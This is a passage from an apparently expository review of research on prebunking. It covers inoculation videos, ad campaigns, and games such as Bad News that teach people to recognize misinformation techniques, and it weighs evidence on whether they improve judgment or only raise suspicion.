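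Pfänder and Altay found that people doubted true news more than they believed false news. They measured how far ratings of true news fell below the top of the scale and how far ratings of false news rose above the bottom. In an illustration on a scale from 0 to 1, true news averaged 0.60 and false news 0.36, so the errors were 0.40 and 0.36. Across all the studies, the error was 0.32 standard deviations larger for true news. The difference was 0.58 for news that went against people's politics, but there was no clear bias either way for news that fit their politics.

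These figures come from average ratings, so the objection by Higham and colleagues applies to them. Studies with a four-point scale found excess doubt of 0.51, while those with a seven-point scale found almost none. The studies differed in other ways too, but such a large gap suggests part of the result depends on the scale. Pfänder and Altay still found the same overall pattern using d′ and c in the studies where they had individual answers.

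The choice of headlines may matter even more. Most of the studies took their false news from fact-checkers, who tend to pick claims that are clearly false. Three papers instead used headlines collected automatically as news outlets published them, which participants judged soon afterward. These participants, all in the United States, were worse at telling true from false and leaned toward believing too much. A trainer should therefore measure learners' thresholds before the course, using the kind of material they see. People who already reject too many true reports could be worse off after a course like Program A, even though they would catch more manipulation.

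## Teaching with short videos

Short videos shown as advertisements can reach many people who would never look for a lesson on manipulation. Roozenbeek and colleagues made their five videos with Jigsaw, a unit of Google that works on threats to open societies. Each video lasts about 90 seconds and has the same three parts.

### What viewers see

The emotional-language video begins with a warning that someone may try to manipulate the viewer. It then explains the technique and ends with a small, made-up comic example of it.

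The scapegoating video follows the same order. A comic example might show a man who burns his dinner, misses his train and loses his keys, then blames all three on his neighbor's cat. Roozenbeek and colleagues kept politics out of their examples so that no viewer would feel attacked and start defending their own side.

In *A Practical Guide to Prebunking Misinformation*, Harjani, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022) warn that fitting all three parts of a prebunk into a very short video can oversimplify the lesson. They also advise choosing an example that does not distress the audience or repeat the misinformation. An absurd example avoids both problems, but the manipulation in it is easy to spot, and a viewer who laughs at it may still not notice when a politician blames a rise in rents on foreigners.

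Biddlestone and colleagues describe their own video scripts in more detail. The one closest to a lesson on scapegoating covers polarization, or deliberate attempts to set groups against each other. It defines the term, then shows a news story about a pineapple-pizza lover doing horrific and possibly illegal things with a pizza, which supposedly proves that such people are a danger to children. The narrator explains that a manipulator can search the internet for a rare case and present it as typical of a whole group. The video ends with a warning to be on guard if a post makes viewers feel upset and outraged at a particular group.

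That advice is easy to remember, but it asks viewers to judge a post by their own reaction, and accurate reports can make people angry too.

### Six randomized studies

Roozenbeek and colleagues tested each video in a separate study and repeated the one on emotional language a year later, with 6,464 Americans in all. Participants were randomly assigned to watch either a training video or a video about freezer burn. They then rated ten invented posts styled like Twitter or Facebook posts, with no author shown. The researchers wrote two versions of each post, similar in length and content, one using the technique and one neutral, and showed each participant one version at random. None of the posts dealt with the topics in the videos, so people could not do well by remembering the examples.

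Participants rated how far they agreed, from 1 to 7, that each post was manipulative or, in the scapegoating study, that it was scapegoating. They also rated their confidence in that judgment, how trustworthy the post was and whether they would share it. (The replication left out confidence.) The researchers then compared the two groups on the gap between their ratings of manipulative and neutral posts. For confidence, they compared ratings of the manipulative posts alone. The table gives the effect of each video in standard deviations:

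| Video | Recognition | Confidence | Trust | Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Emotional language, replication | 0.67 | – | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Incoherence | 0.62 | 0.04* | 0.19 | 0.10* |
| False dichotomies | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Scapegoating | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.10* | 0.11* |
| Personal attacks | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

*Not statistically significant.

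If the scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.49 means the average person who saw the emotional-language video did better than about 69% of the control group. The figure is 75% for the replication and 61% for scapegoating. A figure of 50% would mean the video made no difference. These are substantial effects for a minute and a half of teaching. Roozenbeek and colleagues compare them with a gain of 0.20 from a short written list of tips, although that study measured the detection of false headlines instead.

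The replication also tested whether the order of the questions produced some of the effect on sharing, since someone who has just called a post manipulative may be reluctant to say they would share it. Roozenbeek and colleagues asked the questions in three different orders, and the video improved all three ratings in every order. Participants' politics, education and personality made no consistent difference to the results.

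In every study, ratings of trust and willingness to share changed less than recognition did. People can evidently learn to recognize a manipulative post without trusting it much less. That may be reasonable, since the manipulative posts were not all false.

Higham and colleagues showed that gaps between average ratings can also grow because people answer more boldly. The emotional-language video made people more confident, so some of its effect on recognition may reflect confidence rather than skill. Confidence probably doesn't explain the whole effect, because the incoherence video improved recognition by 0.62 and hardly changed confidence.

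The scapegoating video had the weakest effect on recognition. The study had about 1,080 participants, and the video's true effects on trust and sharing could be anything from zero to a little over 0.2. The weak effect on recognition may be partly because the control group was already good at spotting scapegoating. But Roozenbeek and colleagues offer the same explanation for the incoherence video, which produced one of the larger gains in recognition, so it can't fully explain the difference. Another reason may be that people often need to know the facts to recognize scapegoating.

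All six studies tested people right after the video. Later studies of the emotional-language video examined whether it helps people judge what is true, how much they remember after a month, and whether they apply what they learned in a social media feed.

### Weaker results from other videos

Biddlestone and colleagues showed 1,583 people in Britain a video about polarization, conspiracy theories or fake experts, or the control video about freezer burn. Only the polarization video made people significantly better than the control group at telling posts that used its technique from ordinary ones, by 0.20 standard deviations. Its viewers rated polarizing posts as more manipulative by 0.41, and their ratings of the ordinary counterparts did not change significantly. The conspiracy video also made people more critical of conspiracy posts (0.30), but their gain in telling these from ordinary posts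 (0.17) was not significant.

A second study, of 1,603 Americans split evenly between Republicans and Democrats, tested videos on three fallacies: whataboutism (answering an accusation by pointing at someone else's misconduct), moving the goalposts (demanding different evidence after an argument has met the original demand), and the straw man (attacking a distorted version of what an opponent said). Only the straw man video made people better at telling posts with the fallacy it taught from sound ones, by 0.23. After the goalposts video, people's ratings of how manipulative posts were rose almost as much for sound posts (0.19) as for fallacious ones (0.23), so they had mainly become more suspicious.

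The straw man video shows two politicians debating what to do about young skateboarders. One would leave them alone unless they commit a crime, and the other tells the crowd that this means supporting "old ladies being run over." The video also improved people's ability to spot whataboutism by 0.37, while the whataboutism video improved it by only 0.16, which was not significant. Viewers may therefore learn a more general skill than spotting the technique named in the video, such as noticing whether a speaker answers what the other side said.

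Biddlestone and colleagues found smaller effects than Roozenbeek and colleagues did, perhaps partly because the tests differed. In the earlier studies, all ten posts concerned the technique the video had just taught, so viewers had one thing to look for. Biddlestone and colleagues mixed posts about three techniques, and a real feed is even more varied.

### On YouTube

Roozenbeek and colleagues also ran two of their videos, on emotional language and false dichotomies, as YouTube ads. They chose these two because they had shown the most robust effects. The ads reached about 5.4 million American adults who had recently watched news or political videos. The University of Cambridge's *Social media experiment reveals potential to 'inoculate' millions of users against misinformation* reports that viewers could skip the ad after five seconds and that about 967,000 watched for at least 30 seconds.

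Within a day of seeing an ad, some of these viewers got one question about a headline. In the emotional-language test, the possible answers were a command, emotional language, a false dichotomy or none of these. The researchers compared 11,432 answers from viewers with 11,200 from similar users who had not seen the ads.

The researchers measured the difference with Cohen's h, a standard way of comparing two percentages. The effect was 0.05 for emotional language, 0.13 for false dichotomies and 0.09 overall. Before the study, they had registered 0.10 as the smallest effect they would consider meaningful, so the overall result fell just short and the result for emotional language was half that size. An h of 0.05 means a difference of about 2.5 percentage points when about half the answers are right, and less when the share is much higher or lower. The video therefore helped at most two or three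 more viewers in every hundred recognize emotional language.

Viewers improved on the headline about the sick senior (0.09) and on one about a "horrific TV show" that inspired children to do dangerous stunts (0.08). They hardly improved on a headline about an airline's kindness that "will make you tear up" (0.01). They may have learned to recognize alarm better than sentimentality, but a single headline is weak evidence for that.

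Even these small gains may be overestimates. Fewer than one in five people shown the ads watched for 30 seconds, and those who did may have been more attentive than the control group, which included people who would have skipped the ads.

The ads compare well with ordinary advertising. The two videos together raised recognition by about 5%, while YouTube ads typically raise brand awareness by no more than 1%, according to a Google figure cited by the University of Cambridge. The ads cost about five cents per view.

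### A 19-second video on Instagram

Van der Linden and colleagues got far better results with a much shorter video. In February 2025 they showed a 19-second ad against fearmongering to 375,597 Instagram users in Britain aged 18 to 34. One to ten days later, they asked people who had watched at least half of it which technique a made-up headline used. Of these, 59.6% answered correctly, compared with 38.2% of a control group that had not seen the ad. Five months later the figures were 66.4% and 44.0%, so the gap had not narrowed.

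The first result corresponds to an h of 0.43. This is more than eight times the YouTube figure, although the YouTube video covered much the same technique and was almost five times as long. How the researchers ran the study may explain much of the difference.

Instagram allowed only one question with two answers, and van der Linden and colleagues offered "fearmongering" and "false dilemma." Random guessing would be right half the time, but the control group was right only 38% of the time, so something must have drawn people to the wrong answer. People who don't know the term "false dilemma" may have picked it because the headline looked false. If so, an ad could raise the score a great deal just by making "fearmongering" familiar. The poll also had no "neither" option and, like the YouTube test, no ordinary headline to check for false alarms.

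The two groups may also have differed from the start. Instagram's advertising system doesn't allow true random assignment, so the researchers put users born in April, July or October in the control group. That is a sensible substitute, since birth month should have little to do with skill at spotting manipulation. But only 12% of the users who got the ad watched half of it, and the researchers polled only those. The control group wasn't filtered this way, so it must have included many people who would have scrolled past the ad. A fairer test would show the control group an unrelated ad of the same length and poll only those who watched half of it.

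Response rates were also low, at 0.85% for viewers of the ad and 0.34% for the control group, and each group gave 403 answers. Viewers were almost three times as likely to click on a link to learn more (0.31% against 0.11%). Van der Linden and colleagues treat the extra clicks as an effect of the video, but people who watch ads may be more inclined to click on them.

The follow-up had only 244 answers from viewers and 432 from the control group, and the researchers don't know whether any came from people who had answered the first time. They suggest that the effect lasted because a single simple lesson is easy to remember. But the viewers polled in July had chosen to watch the ad in February. If they were better at spotting manipulation to begin with, the gap would have persisted even if the ad had taught them nothing.

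Even taken at face value, the result provides little evidence about most people who got the ad. If the ad helped only the 12% who watched at least half of it, the average gain across everyone it reached would be about 2.6 percentage points.

Of 472,612 plays, about 42,000 got three-quarters of the way through and only 128 reached the end, so anyone making such a video has to fit the whole lesson into roughly the first 14 seconds. The look of the video may matter too. In pilot tests, 14% of plays of the original version reached the halfway point, compared with 5% for a simplified version and 9% for a less polished one.

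### Google's campaigns

Jigsaw has also used such videos in campaigns about real events. By the fall of 2022, nearly eight million Ukrainians had fled the Russian invasion, and false stories about them were spreading in neighboring countries. Jigsaw's *Defanging Disinformation Campaigns in Central & Eastern Europe* describes six videos for Poland, Czechia and Slovakia. According to Cybersecurity Help's *Google’s prebunking study shows a rise in users capable of spotting disinformation*, two of them ran in each country on YouTube, Facebook, Twitter and TikTok. One dealt with attempts to blame refugees for the rising cost of living, and the other with fearmongering about refugees.

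These videos combined a technique with a particular story, so Jigsaw had to predict which stories would spread. In two weeks, the videos reached nearly a quarter of Poles and a third of Czechs and Slovaks. Jigsaw reports that a survey then found viewers were better at spotting the tactics, but it gives no figures. Better recognition also would not show whether people had become less inclined to blame refugees.

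In February 2023, Fortune (2023) reported that Google was planning a campaign in Germany on the strength of these results, with another in India to follow. The German videos avoided the war, energy and COVID-19 and taught techniques alone. Moonshot, a company that works to reduce online harms, ran this and later campaigns with Google and Jigsaw. Moonshot's *Building Resilience to Disinformation in Ukraine* compares the average gains in recognition:

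| Campaign | Techniques | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2023 | Taking things out of context, whataboutism, fearmongering | 5.4% |
| Indonesia, 2023 | Discrediting, taking things out of context, emotional manipulation | 1.8% |
| European Union, 2024 | Scapegoating, discrediting, taking things out of context | 1.5% |
| Ukraine, 2024 | Emotional manipulation, taking things out of context, astroturfing | 8.7% |

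Moonshot credits the Ukrainian result partly to local influencers, humor and an appeal to national solidarity. The campaigns also differed in their audiences, techniques and test questions, so the comparison can't show which of these mattered. Much of the Ukrainian average comes from a single video on astroturfing (faking grassroots support), which produced a gain of 17.8%. If 8.7% is a simple average of the three videos, the other two gained only about 4% each. Moonshot suggests that the astroturfing video did so well because it gave people a name for something they already saw often.

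The European Union campaign is the only one of the four that taught viewers to recognize scapegoating. Moonshot's *Building Resilience to Misinformation in Europe* describes 50-second cartoons in which a detective looks for signs of manipulation in everyday scenes. The cartoons ran as ads around the June 2024 European elections, aimed mainly at people aged 45 and over, and reached more than 120 million people. In YouTube surveys of 304,565 people, viewers recognized the techniques about 1.5 percentage points more often than people who had not seen the videos. The scapegoating video improved recognition in Germany, France and Italy but not in Poland.

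Moonshot multiplies these gains by the number of people the ads reached and concludes that the campaign helped at least 1.5 million of them. This estimate assumes that survey respondents were typical of everyone the ads reached, including those who paid no attention.

In the fall of 2024, Moonshot also tested the videos on more than 19,000 people in 12 countries, this time with ordinary headlines as well as manipulative ones. The scapegoating video improved people's ability to tell the two apart by 4.3% in Western Europe but only 0.1% in the East, where people were already better at spotting scapegoating. This fits Roozenbeek and colleagues' explanation for their weak result. But the video also helped highly educated people (3.7%) much more than less educated people (0.6%), even though Moonshot describes the less educated group as starting with a weaker grasp of manipulation.

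Twenty-second versions of the videos also improved recognition in this test, though less than the full ones. They can run as ads that viewers cannot skip, so an advertiser may have to choose between reaching more people and teaching each person more. Viewers got better at telling manipulative headlines from ordinary ones, and Moonshot concludes from this that the videos did not make people distrust accurate information. But viewers could have improved in this way while becoming more suspicious of both kinds of headlines, as long as their suspicion of the manipulative ones grew more.

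Jigsaw has continued to work on short videos since these campaigns. It helped design the Instagram ad in 2025, and Google paid for the study.

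## Teaching with games and feedback

Players of a training game have to use manipulative techniques themselves, rather than just follow an explanation as they would in a training video. The best-known is *Bad News*, a free browser game that Roozenbeek and van der Linden released in 2018. It takes about 15 minutes to play. According to Seabrooke and colleagues, more than a million people have played it, and it is available in over 20 languages. Early studies suggested that it taught people to spot misinformation, but researchers have since argued over whether it improves players' judgment or only makes them more suspicious.

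### Playing the manipulator

The player becomes a "fake news tycoon" who sets up a news site and tries to gain followers while staying credible. Players read short social media posts and choose what to do next. They gain followers when they choose a manipulation technique, and the game nudges them toward the technique if they avoid it. The six levels, each with its own badge, cover impersonation, emotion, polarization, conspiracy theories, discrediting and trolling. In one post about impersonation, "Joe Bideñ" says he has issued an executive order to rename Canada "North North Dakota."

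In the emotion level, players learn to win followers by stirring up negative feelings. Suppose a player has to report a baby food recall (an invented example). The headline "Company recalls 200 jars after labeling error" would attract little attention, while "They are POISONING our babies" would bring in followers and move the player closer to the emotion badge. By the end of the game, the player has built a "fake news empire" and can challenge friends to do the same.

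Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024) explain in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* that this role-play should also show players how vulnerable they are to manipulation. Showing them this corresponds to the threat in inoculation theory, and the silly posts correspond to the weak dose.

*Harmony Square* works in much the same way, but the player is a secret operative who tries to wreck a peaceful town during an election campaign. *Go Viral!* is a shorter game about COVID-19 misinformation that takes about five minutes, according to Commons Library's *A Guide to Prebunking*.

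No level of *Bad News* is about scapegoating, though the one on polarization comes close. Studies of the game also tend to combine posts that use different techniques into one score, so they provide little evidence of how well the emotion level works by itself.

### Early success

In the first evaluation, published in 2019, Roozenbeek and van der Linden asked more than 14,000 players to rate the reliability of headlines styled as tweets before and after the game. Players rated the false headlines as less reliable afterward. The study had no control group, and both tests used the same headlines.

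Basol and colleagues added a control group in 2020. They recruited 198 people online and had some play *Bad News* and the others play Tetris. Ratings of false tweets fell 0.60 standard deviations further among the *Bad News* players. Basol and colleagues concluded that the game "significantly improves people's ability to spot misinformation techniques." But Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023) point out in *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* that participants rated 18 false tweets and only three true ones. The analysis dealt with the false ones, so a game that made people doubt everything would have produced the same result.

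### More suspicion, but no better judgment

In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalyzed data from five studies of *Bad News* and *Go Viral!* They used ROC curves to separate discrimination from response bias. When the true and false items were comparable, neither game improved discrimination. Players answered "false" more often for both true and false items.

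Seabrooke and colleagues, from the same group at the University of Southampton, list the results of individual *Bad News* experiments. The table shows some of them, including two by Maertens and colleagues and one that Iyengar and colleagues ran in India. Changes in players' scores after the game are in standard deviations, and the numbers of participants include any control group.

| Experiment | Participants | Discrimination | Suspicion |
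|---|---|---|---|
| Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2019 | about 14,200 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Basol and colleagues, 2020 | 198 | 0.09* | 0.47 |
| Maertens and colleagues, 2021, first experiment | 118 | 0.12* | 1.40 |
| Maertens and colleagues, 2021, second experiment | 110 | 0.20* | 0.87 |
| Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden, 2022, first experiment | 1,216 | 0.02* | 0.37 |
| Iyengar and colleagues, 2023 | 1,002 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

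*Not statistically significant.

Suspicion rose in all six experiments, and in five it rose much more than discrimination did. The gain in the 2019 study is hard to interpret because players already rated the true headlines nearly as high as possible before the game. That leaves the Indian study as the only clear success.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham argue that this kind of suspicion can do more damage than gullibility, since people who reject sound evidence for COVID-19 vaccines may do more harm than people who blame 5G towers for the disease.

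Graham and colleagues then tested the game on new participants. Four teams of undergraduates at the University of Victoria in Canada each repeated the experiment by Basol and colleagues, testing 353 students in all. They used eight true tweets instead of three, alongside 24 false ones. Each team chose its own tweets and worded its own rating scale.

All four teams found that ratings of false tweets fell after the game, as Basol and colleagues had reported, but ratings of true tweets fell too. Across the teams, the drop was 0.58 standard deviations for false tweets and 0.51 for true ones. One team found a larger drop for false tweets (0.64 against 0.36), but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.04). The ROC analysis showed no improvement in players' ability to tell true tweets from false ones. The data were about eight times more likely if the game had no effect on this ability than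 if it had one.

*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* leaves open the possibility that players rated the true tweets lower only because they used the scale differently. Someone who rates a true tweet 6 before the game and 5 afterward may have started to doubt it, or may believe it just as much but have become stricter about giving high ratings.

The tests may also have encouraged suspicion. Three-quarters of the Canadian tweets were false, so it was sensible for students to grow more doubtful as they read them. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest in their consensus statement that the general skepticism in such studies may partly come from tests with more false items than true ones. But the Tetris players saw the same tweets, and their suspicion rose much less.

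### A larger reanalysis and a new test

Simchon and colleagues, including van der Linden, responded with a much larger reanalysis of 33 experiments on games and videos, with 37,025 participants. Both formats improved participants' ability to tell reliable news from unreliable news, and neither increased response bias. Simchon and colleagues conclude that the training can be used widely without making people distrust credible news.

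Stafford, a psychologist who reviewed the dispute, praises the reanalysis for its open data and code and its preregistration (publishing the plan in advance). The reanalysis made him more inclined to believe that the training works. He still has doubts because all 33 experiments come from proponents of inoculation and may share the same flaws.

Seabrooke and colleagues looked again at the Indian study, whose result might have been due to the Indian headlines, the Indian participants or the fixed order of the two sets of headlines. In their preregistered experiment, which reversed that order for about half of the 150 Indian participants, the average AUC was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it. The data were about ten times more likely if the game made no difference to discrimination than if it did. Suspicion did not change significantly either.

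The new data do not support the idea that an easier second set of headlines explains the original result. The 74 people who saw the sets in the original order did not improve either, and a group of that size should have been enough to detect a gain as large as the original 0.45. They became somewhat more suspicious (0.25), but the evidence for that was weak.

The two studies also recruited differently, with Iyengar and colleagues finding participants through Indian colleges and Seabrooke and colleagues using an online research platform. The headlines were older by the time of the second study. Each test had six false headlines and only two true ones. None of the false headlines corresponded to the emotion level, so neither study can show whether that lesson worked.

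A study of 516 Swedish high school students had a more favorable result, with their average AUC rising from 0.87 to 0.91 after they played *Bad News* in class. Seabrooke and colleagues call this gain negligible, at 0.06 standard deviations. That figure looks too low, because a rise of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1 would normally be a larger fraction of a standard deviation. But the Swedish study had no control group, and the students took the same test twice, so some of the gain may have come from practice.

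### Why the reanalyses disagree

The number of experiments partly explains the difference. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham looked at two games, while Simchon and colleagues included videos and had far more data. Most of the gains in discrimination in the table are too small to be statistically significant, but all of them are positive. Two further experiments listed by Seabrooke and colleagues, each with two sets of headlines, also gave small positive results, from 0.05 to 0.16. Several small gains can be convincing together even when none is convincing alone. The early results are therefore as consistent with a small improvement in judgment as with none, though they also show a much larger rise in suspicion.

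The small number of true items made any improvement hard to detect. Basol and colleagues used 18 false tweets and three true ones. AUC depends on how many pairs of a true and a false tweet a participant rates in the right order. Each true tweet appears in a third of the pairs, so changing the rating of one true tweet can move a participant's AUC by up to a third. With two true headlines, as in the Indian studies, it can move by up to a half. Scores this variable can easily hide a small gain, or show a false one if a single headline is unusual.

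The kind of test item also matters. The video studies by Roozenbeek and colleagues compared versions of the same post with and without the technique the video had just taught. Most of the game studies compared false headlines with unrelated true ones, which people may judge by what they already know about the subject. Training that helps with matched posts may do little for real headlines, and averaging the results from both kinds of item would hide that.

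The two groups also analyzed the ratings differently. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham compared discrimination before and after the game within each experiment. Simchon and colleagues fitted a single hierarchical model to all 33 experiments, so each experiment's results affect the estimates for the others. Such a model can find an effect too small to stand out in any one experiment, but it relies more on the assumption that the experiments measure roughly the same thing.

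A small decision about the ratings can affect the result. Researchers who turn a seven-point scale into "true" and "false" have to decide what to do with a 4. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, a separate meta-analysis, counts 4s as missing and leaves out the participants who gave them. This could remove the people whom training had made unsure, who matter most in a dispute about suspicion.

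Several of the early experiments had no control group, which probably exaggerated the effect on suspicion. The Tetris players in Canada became slightly more suspicious (0.22) without any training. This increase cannot explain the whole effect, because the Canadian *Bad News* players became much more suspicious than the Tetris players.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham also used data from the game's developers, so who ran the studies doesn't fully explain the disagreement. It matters more for new data. Graham and colleagues found no improvement in their own experiments, and neither did Seabrooke and colleagues, while the 33 experiments that Simchon and colleagues combined all came from the other side. Each side also chose which experiments to combine and how to analyze them.

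It is therefore unclear whether *Bad News* by itself improves judgment, and whether its effect on suspicion would still appear in a better test. Such a test would need many more true items, so that there are about as many true as false, and researchers with no stake in the result. It would also need a better control group, because a control group that plays Tetris sees no misinformation during the game. Seabrooke and colleagues suggest a control game with the same posts and rewards but no lesson on spotting fake news.

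Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, describe a preregistered meta-analysis that may still provide an independent assessment. It will apply signal detection theory to many kinds of training and warnings. They wrote that it was not yet clear whether these helped people tell true information from false or just made them more skeptical. None of the first 13 experiments they had processed involved a game.

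### The meta-analysis of 42 studies

An earlier meta-analysis, *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), seems to favor the training. It combined 42 studies with 42,530 participants. Inoculation made people rate misinformation as less credible (by 0.36 standard deviations) and real information as more credible (by 0.20). It also improved discernment, the difference between the two ratings, by 0.20.

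These averages include many studies that used texts or graphics to refute particular claims, and the results for games are less encouraging. Lu and colleagues grouped games with videos as active formats, which had no effect on how credible people found real information (−0.03), while passive formats raised its credibility by 0.38. Training that taught techniques hardly raised it (0.04), compared with 0.40 for training about particular claims. This makes sense, because a refutation often includes correct facts that help people recognize true statements on the same subject, while a lesson on trolling or emotional language does not.

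The estimate for misinformation may also be too high. Lu and colleagues found signs that studies with weak results had gone unpublished, and adjusting for this reduced the effect from 0.36 to 0.14, which was no longer significant. They found no such signs for discernment. Lu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Correction*, later clarified that one included study was not fully randomized, but that leaving it out gave comparable results.

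Lu and colleagues found no significant difference between studies by van der Linden's team and studies by others, and took this as a sign that the results were reliable. But they could not make this comparison for discernment, the outcome in dispute, because only 12 studies measured it and all came from five articles coauthored by van der Linden. One of those articles is Roozenbeek and colleagues' paper on the five videos, so the estimate of 0.20 is not specific to games. The estimate is also based on differences between average ratings, which can grow when people just give more extreme ratings.

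Seabrooke and colleagues looked at the studies included in both Lu and colleagues' meta-analysis and the one by Modirrousta-Galian and Higham. For these studies, Lu and colleagues mostly found that real news became less credible too. The two meta-analyses therefore agree more closely than their main results suggest.

### Adding feedback

Seabrooke and colleagues offer several reasons why *Bad News* might fail to improve judgment. The game gives players plenty of practice with misinformation but very little with true news. The techniques it teaches may also be common in true news, so spotting them does not show that a story is false. And people seem to judge headlines largely by intuition, which explicit rules may not improve. An alternative is to show learners many examples and tell them after each answer whether they were right.

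Leder and colleagues, who include the game's developers, added this kind of practice in six experiments. The first had 191 participants from several countries. Everyone rated 12 tweets, nine false and three true, then played *Bad News* and rated 12 different tweets. After rating each tweet in this second round, a randomly chosen group picked the technique they thought it used, then got feedback on whether the tweet was real or fake and which technique it contained. A week later, everyone rated the original 12 tweets again.

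Without feedback, the game lowered ratings of false tweets by 0.14 standard deviations after a week and hardly changed ratings of true ones (0.03). Compared with people who played without feedback, those who received it lowered their ratings of false tweets by a further 0.56 standard deviations and raised their ratings of true ones by 1.03. The feedback was on different tweets, so they could not have just remembered the answers.

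They may have learned to answer more boldly, however. They got positive feedback only for ratings at the ends of the scale, such as 1 or 2 for a false tweet. Leder and colleagues therefore compared three kinds of feedback in a second randomized experiment, with just over 300 people in Britain. One group learned only whether each rating was on the correct side of the midpoint. Another also had to identify the technique. A third saw the most extreme correct rating, 1 for false tweets and 7 for true ones. The table shows how their ratings had changed after a week, compared with those of people who played without feedback:

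| Feedback | False tweets | True tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | −0.35 | +0.47 |
| Right or wrong, plus the technique | −0.21* | +0.41 |
| Right or wrong, plus the extreme rating | −0.71 | +0.74 |

*Not statistically significant.

Showing the extreme rating had the largest effect, but Leder and colleagues advise against it because it rewards black-and-white thinking. The gains with plain feedback are more convincing because nobody in that group had to give an extreme rating to be right. Asking people to identify the technique did not help them judge reliability, and Leder and colleagues suggest that it may have distracted them. It also did not make them significantly better at naming techniques a week later.

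The other four experiments took place inside the live games. Players rated items before and after the game, and those in the versions with feedback also did a short exercise just before the final test. In *Harmony Square*, the exercise used five new headlines, three of them misleading. One misleading headline presented a microchip company's new office in the home town of "Big Pharma" as a sign that "chipping" was imminent. Players who accepted it learned that it hinted at a hidden conspiracy. Players who called an ordinary headline misleading got a reminder that "sometimes a headline is just a headline" and a warning not to be too skeptical.

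The next table shows changes from before to after the game, in standard deviations. The AUC result for *Bad News* without feedback comes from Seabrooke and colleagues.

| Game and experiment | Feedback | False items | True items | Rating gap | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harmony Square* (3) | No | −0.46 | −0.32 | 0.02* | – |
| *Harmony Square* (3) | Yes | −0.16 | +0.57 | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| *Bad News* (4) | No | −0.32 | −0.19 | 0.07 | −0.05* |
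| *Bad News* (4) | Yes | −0.24 | +0.15 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| *Bad News* (5) | Yes | −0.15 | +0.17 | 0.27 | 0.06* |
| *Bad News* (6) | Yes | −0.12 | +0.25 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

*Not statistically significant.

Without feedback, players of both games became more doubtful of true items as well as false ones, much as the critics had reported. With feedback, ratings of true items rose, and ratings of false items still fell, but by less. Most of the improvement in discernment therefore came from recognizing real news.

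A general shift toward trust or suspicion cannot explain this pattern, because it would have moved both kinds of ratings in the same direction. More extreme answers could, because they make high ratings higher and low ratings lower. AUC is a better measure here, and it improved much less than the rating gap did. In the fourth experiment, feedback appeared to increase the rating gap by 0.30 but AUC by only 0.06. Seabrooke and colleagues call the gains from feedback in *Bad News* negligible, which is fair for the fourth and fifth experiments but less so for the sixth. The gain in *Harmony Square* was larger still.

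These four experiments also provide weaker evidence than the first two, because Leder and colleagues could not assign players at random. They instead switched the feedback on and off at different times, so the players in each period may have differed. No group did the exercise without playing the game, so the feedback might have worked just as well alone. Leder and colleagues reply that few people would volunteer for a plain headline quiz, while many choose to play a game with a story and jokes. That is a good reason to keep the game, but it does not show that the game improves learning.

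Leder and colleagues also think the critics exaggerate the harm from games without feedback. If a true headline's rating falls from 6.5 to 6 on a seven-point scale, people still consider it very reliable. But the same half-point drop could take a less obvious true report from 4.2 to 3.7 and turn slight belief into slight disbelief. In the fourth experiment, a headline from *The Guardian* about the world's biggest brands lost no significant credibility without feedback, while one from *Psychology Today* about exercise and the brain did. Leder and colleagues suggest that players may have known *The Guardian* better. Suspicion may therefore do the most harm to true reports that people have little other reason to trust.

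Leder and colleagues have since added feedback to *Bad News*, *Harmony Square* and *Go Viral!*, so findings from the earlier versions may not apply to the current ones. The main lesson for designers of new training is to include ordinary messages in the practice and correct learners who wrongly call these manipulative. The feedback should not reward extreme answers.

The exercises in the live games asked whether a headline was misleading, which mixes up its wording and its truth. Training on emotional language should also separate these two questions. For each of the four hospital headlines, a learner should judge whether the wording is emotional and whether the claim is true, and get feedback on both answers. Someone who calls the furious true headline emotional but false would then learn that only the first answer was right. The furious headlines in the exercise should also be true about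 as often as those the learner is likely to meet. If nearly all of them are false, people will learn from the feedback to disbelieve anything angry.

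## Protecting belief in true but emotional statements

A trainee watches a video about emotional language and learns to notice words chosen to provoke anger. Later she reads a true report: "Nursing home left my father in AGONY for nine hours and not one of them cared." She spots the emotional wording, but then goes beyond what the video taught and decides that the report is probably false. The training has made her reject a true statement, even though she recognized the technique correctly.

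People can easily make the mistake of rejecting a claim because its wording is emotional, since trainers usually present such wording as a feature of misinformation. Emotional wording can be a reason for slightly more doubt. In the earlier example with partly invented rates, it raised the chance that a claim was false from 20% to about 29%, which is still far too low to justify rejecting the claim. The mistake does the most harm to people with real grievances, since someone describing a parent's suffering is unlikely to do it calmly.

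Average belief in true statements can rise even when training makes people doubt the emotional ones. Suppose people believe 70% of true statements before training, whether the wording is plain or emotional. Afterward they believe 75% of the plain ones but only 55% of the emotional ones. If eight of the ten true statements in the test are plain, average belief rises from 70% to 71%, and a trainer who looks only at the average concludes that the training did no harm.

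### Adding an accuracy prompt

To separate wording from truth, Pennycook and colleagues ran five studies with 7,286 online participants, using headlines based on real examples of true and false news and varying whether the wording was emotionally manipulative. A training video on emotional language helped people identify the manipulation, as in earlier studies, but it didn't help them tell true headlines from false ones. Two of the researchers, Beth Goldberg and Stephan Lewandowsky, had also worked on the original study of the five training videos, so this result did not come only from outside critics.

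The test may be part of the explanation, since noticing emotional wording can't help people judge truth if it is equally common in true and false headlines. Discernment scores can also stay the same when people believe true headlines less, if their belief in false headlines falls by the same amount.

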